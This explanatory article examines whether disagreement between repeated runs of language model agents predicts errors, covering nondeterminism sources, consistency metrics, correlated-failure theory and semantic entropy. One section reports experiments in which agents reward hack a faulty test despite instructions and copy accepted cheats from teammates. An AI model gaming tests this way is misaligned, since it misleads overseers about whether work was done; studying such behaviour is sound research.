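# Is run-to-run variability in language model agents a useful safety signal?

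## What is run-to-run variability, and how is it measured?

Run-to-run variability is the tendency of an AI agent to act differently when it attempts the same task more than once. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, calling a tool such as a search engine or a database, reading the result, and going on to its next action until it ends the task. For example, an agent given the same customer's refund request twice might pay the refund the first time and pass the case to a human colleague the second time. This variation is mostly a nuisance for people who test agents, because it makes their scores less precise. But if an agent is more likely to be wrong or do something dangerous when its repeated attempts disagree, an operator could treat disagreement as a warning without knowing the right answer in advance.

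A run is one complete attempt at a task from a fresh start, and its trajectory is the sequence of actions and observations in it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the trajectory as one long string that starts with the opening prompt and then alternates between the model's responses and the tool's replies. The replies are included because the model reads them before it acts again. The outcome of a run is the final state of the environment, as defined in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic. An agent may finish by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

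### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which each of four tokens stands for a support agent's next move. At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 0.64, escalates with 0.20, asks a question with 0.14 and denies the request with 0.02. The probability of a lookup rises to 0.87 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.45 at temperature 2, where the probability of a denial rises to 0.08. Setting the temperature to zero usually means that the software always picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing at random.

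A different token often changes only the phrasing of a chatbot's reply, but it can change what an agent does. The model computes each token from the text so far, and the finished text may be a tool call. A different call returns a different result, and every later step builds on that result. Bjarnason and colleagues saw this in 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues for coding agents to resolve. Two runs on the same issue often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and ended up with different repair strategies.

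Runs can differ even at temperature zero, which should in theory remove the variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from Thinking Machines Lab, attributes this to rounding combined with changes in batch size. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order changes between runs because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the fastest arithmetic routines add in a different order for different batch sizes. The same prompt therefore yields slightly different scores at different times, which can change the top token when two are nearly tied.

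The lab asked one model for 1,000 completions of the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman, at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

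Such routines are slower. In the lab's own test, they took 42 seconds and the standard software took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of about 34% for a later version. Most users of a commercial service cannot choose whether to use them. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the number and type of processors also change the output, most of all in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes variation at temperature zero in both production and offline systems.

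For agents, the effect is large enough to show in overall benchmark scores. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of three models in two agent programs, ten times over the whole benchmark. At temperature zero, the standard deviation of the score was between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points, and it was at least as large as at the model's usual temperature in all six pairings. Lowering the temperature can also reduce the score itself. DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% of issues solved to 20.4% in one of the two programs, while Devstral-2's score barely changed.

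The rest of the variation comes from outside the model. Databases and web pages change, tools time out, and providers update the model. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the seed of the random number generator can make the sampling repeatable but does not stop a web page from changing. The computer on which the agent works can also matter. In internal experiments, Anthropic found a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists two more possible sources of variation, an ambiguous task description and the scorer that grades the result.

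### What counts as a repeat

Repeating a task means giving the agent an identical input, so rewording the request is a different experiment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines consistency as sameness under identical conditions, and robustness as how well performance holds up when conditions change, including the wording. An agent that always books the right flight when asked for "Friday morning" and always books the wrong one when asked for "Friday AM" is perfectly consistent but lacks robustness.

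An agent that has a memory, or that retrieves documents before it starts, may receive a different prompt on its second run even if the user types the same words, so identical inputs can be hard to arrange. The runs should also be independent. If the agent cancels an order in a shared database in run 1, it faces a different task in run 2. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave every run a fresh random seed and used tools that keep no record of earlier calls. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, used simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs had to come from the model.

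### Outcome, path and resources

Runs can differ in their outcome, the path the agent takes to it, and the resources it uses. Rabanser and colleagues measure these three separately, and a later survey, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), uses the same division. An invented task shows why one number can't measure all three. A customer wants to return a $60 kettle. The shop's policy allows a $40 refund and requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before paying. The grader checks only the amount paid. Five runs go as follows.

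| Run | Tool calls, in order | Refund paid | Tokens used | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up order, read policy, pay refund | $40 | 2,000 | success |
| 2 | look up order, read policy, pay refund | $40 | 3,000 | success |
| 3 | look up order, read policy, pay refund | $40 | 4,000 | success |
| 4 | look up order, pay refund | $60 | 1,500 | failure |
| 5 | look up order, read policy, escalate to a human | none | 6,000 | failure |

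The simplest measure is the agreement score, which Mehta defines as the share of runs that give the most common answer. Three of the five runs give the most common refund, $40, so the score is 0.6. Computing the score doesn't require knowing the correct refund, which makes it attractive as an alarm.

Measuring outcome consistency does require grading each run as a success or failure. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, the variance of its result (1 for success, 0 for failure) is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues divide the variance by that maximum and subtract the result from 1, which gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². With p = 0.6, the kettle task scores 0.2², or 0.04, close to the score of 0 for a task with p = 0.5. Averaging the scores over many tasks can distinguish between agents with the same success rate. An agent that always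 solves the same 60% of its tasks and never solves the rest scores 1, while one that solves every task 60% of the time scores 0.04.

An agent that always fails also scores 1, since p = 0 gives (−1)². The measure is designed to describe uniformity separately from ability, so a high value does not show whether the agent performs well.

Two other measures do track success. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and coding benchmarks adopted it because a test suite can pick out the working program from several attempts. A customer service agent gets only one attempt per customer, so *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. In this benchmark, an agent serves simulated shoppers and airline passengers, each played by another language model, and the final database is compared with the one correct end state. For n runs with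 c successes, the estimates are pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), averaged over tasks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

The five kettle runs form ten pairs. Both runs succeed in three of these pairs, so pass^2 is 0.3. Both runs fail in only one pair, runs 4 and 5, so pass@2 is 0.9. At k = 1 both measures equal the plain success rate, 0.6. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row.

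That arithmetic is misleading when applied to the average success rate across a benchmark's tasks. GPT-4o, a leading model when *τ-bench* appeared, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had a 61% chance of solving each task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The actual figure was higher because GPT-4o solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

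It helps to set the kettle runs beside three extreme agents, each with five runs.

| Measure | Kettle runs | Always right | Same wrong refund every time | Five different wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement score | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pass@2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| pass^2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike outcome consistency, the agreement score can detect an agent that fails in five different ways. Neither measure distinguishes an agent that is always right from one that repeats the same mistake.

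Yagubyan compares the paths of different runs using tool-sequence similarity. The edit distance between two runs is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list of tool names into the other. Dividing this by the length of the longer list and subtracting the result from 1 gives the pair's score, and the measure is the average over all pairs. Runs 1 to 3 have identical lists, so their three pairs score 1. Run 4 omits one of their calls and run 5 replaces one, so the six pairs that match run 4 or 5 with one of runs 1 to 3 score 2/3. Runs 4 and 5 are two edits apart and score 1/3. The average over the ten pairs is 0.73. Rabanser and colleagues use the same calculation, along with a looser one that compares how often each type of action occurs and ignores the order. Mehta counts distinct sequences, of which the kettle task has three.

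Two runs can call the same tools with different inputs, which argument consistency measures. It compares the runs step by step. For each pair of runs that both reach a step, it divides the number of inputs the two calls share by the number of distinct inputs across both calls. Two refund calls that name the same order but different amounts share one of three distinct inputs, so they score 1/3. Calls to different tools score 0. Suppose run 3 searched the policy for "returns" where the others searched for "refunds", and all other calls to the same tool matched, apart from the amount in run 4. The pairs then score 10 out of 10 at the first step, 3 out of 10 at the second and 3 out of 6 at the third (run 4 has no third step), for a total of 16 out of 26, or 0.62. Run 3's search word lowers the score even though it made no difference to the customer. Yagubyan's agents also varied more in their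 arguments than in their choice of tools.

Finally, resource consistency is exp(−x), where x is the standard deviation of each resource's use divided by its mean, averaged over the types of resource. An agent that uses the same amount on every run scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues count only successful runs, because failing can itself change how much a run uses. The three successful kettle runs average 3,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, which gives a score of exp(−1/3), or 0.72.

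### Scoring an alarm

Researchers usually measure how well disagreement between runs predicts failure with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen failure as more suspect than a randomly chosen success. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank successes as more suspect than failures.

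Suppose an agent attempts five tasks, and define suspicion as one minus the agreement score. The agent's most common answer is wrong on two tasks, with suspicion 0.6 and 0.2, and right on the other three, with suspicion 0.4, 0 and 0. The failure has the higher suspicion in five of the six possible pairs of a failure and a success, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the agent instead gave the same wrong answer on all five runs of the second failed task, that task's suspicion would drop to 0. It would then tie with two of the successes and rank below the third. Ties count half, so AUROC would fall to 4/6, or 0.67.

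### Reliable is not the same as right

In measurement theory, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result is correct. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too heavy every morning is reliable but not valid. Agreement between runs is evidence of reliability, but experiments are needed to tell whether it is also evidence of validity. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) describes this problem in an agent that is highly consistent because it repeats the same failing plan.

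In engineering, according to Rabanser and colleagues, reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a given time under given conditions. An agent that fails every time is unreliable by this definition, although it is perfectly reliable in the measurement-theory sense because its results never vary. Rabanser and colleagues use the term more broadly than either field, to cover consistency, robustness, the ability to foresee failure and the severity of failures. By their measures, recent models have gained much more in accuracy than in reliability.

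### Error and harm

Failure is also different from harm. Run 5 of the kettle task counts as a failure, but it only handed the case to a person. Run 4 failed and cost the shop $20. Runs 1 to 3 succeeded, but like run 4, they paid out money without verifying who was asking for it. Each of these three runs would have paid $40 to a thief with someone else's order number. Because the grader marked all three as correct and they agree completely, neither the success rate nor any measure of consistency between them reveals the problem.

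Real benchmarks have the same gap. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can earn full marks on *τ-bench* even if the agent processed a return without the explicit confirmation that the policy requires. Conversely, Anthropic's guide reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in the benchmark's successor by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off, though the airline might not consider that a success.

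Rabanser and colleagues compare two imaginary file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One misnames a folder when it fails, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. They therefore score rule violations and the severity of the damage separately from success. They also leave both out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average.

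## What can agreement between runs show in principle?

Agents make the same mistake on nearly every run of some tasks, so agreement between runs is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it would be if mistakes fell on tasks purely by chance. If they did fall by chance, and an agent got one task in ten wrong, two runs would both be wrong on one task in a hundred and three runs on one in a thousand. A few agreeing runs would then come close to proving an answer right.

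### Why independent runs fail together

Let q(x) be the probability that a run fails on task x. Two fresh runs of the same task do not affect each other, so they both fail with probability q(x)². Averaging this over all the tasks an agent receives gives the overall rate of double failure, E[q²], where E stands for the average. The variance of q is E[q²] − E[q]², so

P(both runs fail) = E[q]² + Var(q).

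Someone who knew only the average failure rate would predict E[q]². The variance is added to that, and it is zero only if every task is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) built this model in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* to analyze N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. Engineers hoped this would make critical software safer. Here q(x) is the share of a population of programmers whose program would fail on input x. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the formula with two similar coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If each condition holds half the time, each coin lands tails half the time overall. The coins don't influence each other, but because they share the condition, both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² +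 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent.

The excess can be far larger than in the coin example. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) rewrite the formula as the chance that a second version fails given that the first one did, which is E[q] + Var(q)/E[q]. Take two agents that each fail 10% of the time. One has a 10% chance of failing on every task, so after a failure its second run fails only 10% of the time, and comparing the two runs would expose most of its mistakes. The other always fails on a tenth of its tasks and never on the rest. Its Var(q) is 0.09, so after a failure its second run fails with probability 0.1 + 0.09/0.1 = 1, and comparing the runs would expose none of its mistakes.

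The problem remains even when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, programs fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000, but up to 10% of programs fail on a few of the inputs. A majority vote among five versions then cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas it would cut it more than a hundred-thousandfold if failures were independent. There may also be inputs on which more than half of programs fail. Adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely on those inputs, so the system's failure rate cannot fall below a certain level, however many versions vote. In another of their examples, seven versions fail less often than any larger number.

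### Tests with separately written programs

The model doesn't specify how much q varies in practice. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with the others. The program, part of a hypothetical anti-missile system, reads radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random acceptance tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the 241 values in each output with those of a trusted reference program.

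Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, and on two of those, eight programs failed together. A shared education at one university did not explain the excess, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities. Some of the mistakes were easy to make. For example, to check whether three points lie on a line, more than one student tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot 180 degrees.

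Knight and Leveson warned that a result from one problem might not extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The main shared mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

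Voting still reduced failures, from 387 inputs for the average program to 131 for the average trio. Most of the gain came from outvoting rare bad programs, since the worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst trio on 419. But voting cannot correct a mistake that two programs in a trio share.

Repeated runs of one agent should overlap more than programs from 69 different set-ups. The closest comparison is in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, for which Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write several solutions to each of 224 contest problems, then simulated majority votes. Across all combinations, majority votes among three solutions achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all three solutions came from the same model, the figure was 27%, and with five solutions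 from one model it was 24%. The study tested single pieces of code rather than whole agent runs, but it sampled each model repeatedly on the same prompts, much as an operator does when rerunning an agent.

A different agent can provide a better second opinion than another run of the same agent. Popov and Littlewood describe an extension of the model in which the two versions come from different methods, A and B. The covariance of q for A and q for B then replaces the variance, and it is negative if tasks that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. Two such agents could fail together less often than if their failures were independent, which repeated runs of a single agent can never do on average. But using different agents does not guarantee this gain. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding tools failed on exactly the same inputs.

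### A hundred tasks

An invented example shows what this does to an alarm based on disagreement. An agent faces 100 tasks of three kinds:

- On 70 easy tasks, each run is right with probability 0.95.
- On 20 coin-flip tasks, each run is right half the time.
- On 10 trap tasks, each run gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.95 and is otherwise right.

On the easy and coin-flip tasks, no two wrong answers match. The operator accepts an answer only if every run gives it.

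| Runs that must agree | Tasks answered | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 77.0% |
| 2 | 77 | 88.3% |
| 3 | 71 | 87.9% |
| 10 | 48 | 87.5% |

The second run exposes most of the wrong answers on coin-flip tasks, but further runs only reduce the number of tasks answered. With three runs, the operator accepts about 60 right answers on easy tasks, 2.5 right answers on coin-flip tasks and 8.6 wrong answers on trap tasks. With ten runs, these numbers fall to 42, almost zero and 6.

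The ceiling arises because k runs all agree with probability 0.95ᵏ on both easy tasks and trap tasks, ignoring the negligible chance that every run gets a trap task right. Agreement therefore doesn't help the operator tell the two apart. Easy tasks outnumber trap tasks seven to one at the start, and the ratio is the same among answers on which all ten runs agree, so 87.5% of those answers are right.

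Someone who knew only the 77% average and treated all tasks alike would expect much more from agreement. They would calculate that, even if every wrong answer were identical, three agreeing runs would be right 97% of the time, and ten agreeing runs would be wrong about six times in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula accounts for the difference. The average of q is 0.23, so a naive estimate is that two runs both fail on 0.23², or 5.3%, of tasks. The variance of q adds 8.9 percentage points, for a total of 14.2%. This total includes double failures whether or not the outputs match, so the alarm catches some of them. Per 100 tasks, about 5.2 double failures have two different wrong answers, which the operator notices, and the other 9 have matching wrong answers.

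The exact ceiling depends on how consistently trap tasks draw the same wrong answer. If each run on a trap task gave that answer with probability 0.8, ten agreeing runs would be right 97.5% of the time. With probability 0.99, ten agreeing runs would be right only 82% of the time, and fifty would be wrong more often than right, because by then most of the easy tasks would have had at least one stray answer. An operator can't tell from agreement alone which probability applies, and would need graded tasks to find out. Mehta found that 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, drew consistent behaviour and a wrong majority answer, so ten traps in a hundred is at the upper end of that range.

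How well the alarm works also depends on which answer it is supposed to judge. If the operator acts on a single run, disagreement among many other runs of the task is a moderately good warning in this example, with an AUROC of 0.65. If the operator instead takes the most common of many answers, that answer will be right on all the easy and coin-flip tasks and wrong on all the traps, for an accuracy of 90%. The tasks with the most disagreement are then all answered correctly, so the AUROC drops to 0.39, which is worse than guessing.

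Political theorists have found a similar limit in juries. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) argue that jurors in a courtroom all see the same evidence, so their votes are not independent in the way the theorem requires. If that evidence points to the wrong person, adding jurors only makes the wrong verdict more likely. Repeated runs of an agent share even more than jurors do, because they also use the same model.

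### How much a few runs reveal

The hundred-task example used the true probabilities, which an operator never sees. Let s* be the share of runs that would give the commonest answer if the agent repeated the task forever, and let ŝ be the agreement score from k runs. Mehta applies Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of independent yes-or-no results strays from its long-run value, and gets

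|ŝ − s*| ≤ √(ln(2/δ)/(2k)), with probability at least 1 − δ.

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.69. The margin for three runs is then √(3.69/6), or 0.78. If all three give the same answer, we can conclude only that the long-run share of that answer is above 0.22, which is almost no information. The margin is 0.43 for ten runs and 0.30 for twenty. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs, so a margin of 0.1 requires 185 runs.

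The inequality is loose partly because it holds for every possible mix of answers, and unanimous runs support a tighter bound. If the most common answer had a long-run share of 0.7, the chance of all ten runs giving it would be only about 3%. Ten identical answers are therefore good evidence that the share is above 0.7, although the Hoeffding margin guarantees only 0.57.

Mehta's proof also has a gap, because it assumes the answer is fixed in advance. The agreement score uses whichever answer is most common, and choosing that answer after the runs tends to overstate how often the agent gives it. An operator can avoid this with one extra run, by taking the first run's answer and counting how many of the next k runs repeat it.

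Even a perfect estimate of s* would not remove the ceiling. It is 0.95 on the easy tasks and 0.95 on the traps.

### When runs influence each other

The formulas above assume that runs of the same task are independent, which they are not if they share a database. A change that one run makes to the database can cause later runs to disagree with that run, but it can also cause them to agree. Suppose that in the kettle example the first run writes "identity verified" on the customer's file without checking, and two later runs rely on the note. The operator sees three runs agree, but the later two agree because they relied on the first run's decision.

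Agents that work in teams are often set up to read each other's output. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how this affects rule-breaking in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had a wrong expected value, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade code written to fit particular tests, and required the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task as specified. An agent could therefore pass the faulty test only by reward hacking, that is, scoring well by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task as intended.

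Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. Three agents that had each seen an accepted cheat would all cheat at least 0.94³, or 83%, of the time, and the check would accept all three programs. An operator looking for disagreement would find little, and would be wrong to count the three as separate confirmations.

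Some agents cheated even with no earlier work to copy. When Vaid told single agents with an empty record that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. A shared instruction can therefore make cheating more common on a task, even among runs that never see each other.

Vaid's results are also relevant to agents that remember their own earlier runs. Agents copied a cheat in 72 of 84 cases when it was shown as their own previous attempt, compared with all 84 when it was shown as a teammate's. Cheating also carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. There, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, so starting fresh removed most of the influence.

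In a larger test, Vaid placed a single cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Part of that gap may come from differences between the problems, since none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence that agents copy.

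The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. For models that do copy, rejecting the cheats is not enough to restore independence between runs. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

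## Does disagreement between repeated answers reveal a model's mistakes?

Researchers first asked language models the same question many times to get better answers, and only later to detect bad ones. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They put a few worked examples in the prompt to make the model write out its reasoning before answering. They then sampled 40 solutions at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, discarded the reasoning, and took the most common final answer.

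Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to converge on one answer, while mistakes tend to vary. In one of their examples, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. When PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, picked the most likely token at every step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25, by different routes.

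On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, self-consistency raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. A much smaller model, UL2, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. The gains were also smaller outside maths, with PaLM going from 85.2% to 88.7% on the harder part of a science quiz, for example. Weighting each vote by the model's probability for that solution made almost no difference, because the model assigned about equal probabilities to its right and wrong solutions. The vote count therefore contained information about correctness that those probabilities did not.

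Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy on GSM8K correlated strongly with the agreement score, the share of samples that gave the most common answer. They suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. But counting identical answers only works if the answers have a fixed form, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter.

### From numbers to sentences

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, extended the idea to whole passages. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and then sampled 20 more from each prompt. In the best version of the method, a language model reads each sample and decides whether it supports a given sentence of the original article. The sentence's score is the share of samples that do not support it. If GPT-3 has invented someone's birthplace, the other samples will probably give different birthplaces.

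Human annotators found false information in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Manakul and colleagues scored the detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are false, averaged over all thresholds for flagging. Guessing would score 0.73, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.93, and the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 0.88.

A harder test was to find the completely invented sentences in articles that were only partly invented. Guessing scored 0.30 and SelfCheckGPT scored 0.53. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the score rose to 0.65. Agreement between samples was therefore a useful but weaker substitute for a reference text.

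### Semantic entropy

Two answers can differ in wording but not in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by measuring how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Their measure, semantic entropy, takes four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, that is, if neither could be true without the other, given the question. A smaller language model makes this judgement.
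3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get p(c).
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94. Merging the two Paris answers gives groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

When a commercial service does not provide these probabilities, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the share of samples in each group instead. For example, a model asked ten times which city hosted the first modern Olympic Games might give six answers that mean Athens, three that mean Paris and one that means London.

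| Group | Samples | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Paris | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| London | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and ln 10, or 2.30, if they all meant different things. If the four wrong answers named four different cities, the agreement score would stay at 0.6 but the entropy would rise to 1.23, because entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread.

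Kuhn and colleagues tested the measure on OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The measure predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied texts. Counting the groups did nearly as well on TriviaQA (0.79) but not on CoQA (0.66). On TriviaQA, ten samples fell into an average of 3.9 groups when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

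Farquhar and colleagues ran a larger test, published in *Nature*, on six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (elementary maths). The researchers withheld the reference texts because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. They graded one answer per question, sampled at a temperature of 0.1, and computed the entropy from ten more sampled at a temperature of 1.

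Averaged over the 30 pairings of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Three alternatives were close to one another and well behind:

- Entropy over wordings, with no grouping, scored 0.691.
- P(True), in which the model sees its own sampled answers and then judges whether its main answer is true, scored 0.698.
- A classifier trained on the model's internal state, using graded answers, scored 0.687. It did worse still when the test questions came from a different dataset than its training questions.

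### Which mistakes it should catch

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with an irrelevant detail such as the random seed. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant and sometimes another one.

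They exclude three other kinds of failure: mistakes that a model repeats because its training data contained them, "lies" told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalization. They add that the method does not address models whose training objectives systematically produce dangerous behaviour. Kuhn and colleagues had already warned that the method offers no protection against deception. Using disagreement to detect deliberate harm therefore goes beyond what its inventors proposed, and their experiments tested only whether answers were correct.

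The AUROC of 0.790 covers all wrong answers, including kinds the method isn't meant to catch. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard it as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. For an operator who wants to know about every mistake, 0.790 is the relevant figure.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In recent comparisons, semantic entropy's performance has ranged from the best of the methods tested to barely better than guessing. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) ranks it first among individual methods on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.801 for the best method that needs only one pass through the model. Semantic entropy also led on BioASQ, but every method did much worse on a set of medical questions.

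*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.77 on one benchmark and 0.54 on another for the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The second figure is less certain because the model got only a few percent of those questions right. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.595 and an approximation of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.579, while a new detector that combines 31 signals reached 0.825. The 0.825 comes from the new detector's best run, on a benchmark its developers chose, but it still suggests that agreement misses much of the available information.

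Reasoning models may consider and reject several answers within one sample, which could leave less for separate samples to reveal. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested this on three open reasoning models and 17 sets of questions. They compared the agreement score with stated confidence, the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. They also averaged the two into a combined signal.

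| Signal | Samples | Maths | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

By these AUROC values, asking the model once how sure it was worked about as well as, or better than, checking whether two samples agreed. Combining both signals with two samples worked better than using either signal alone with eight. Part of the reason is that two samples either match or don't, so agreement only sorts questions into two groups, while stated confidence can also rank the questions within each group.

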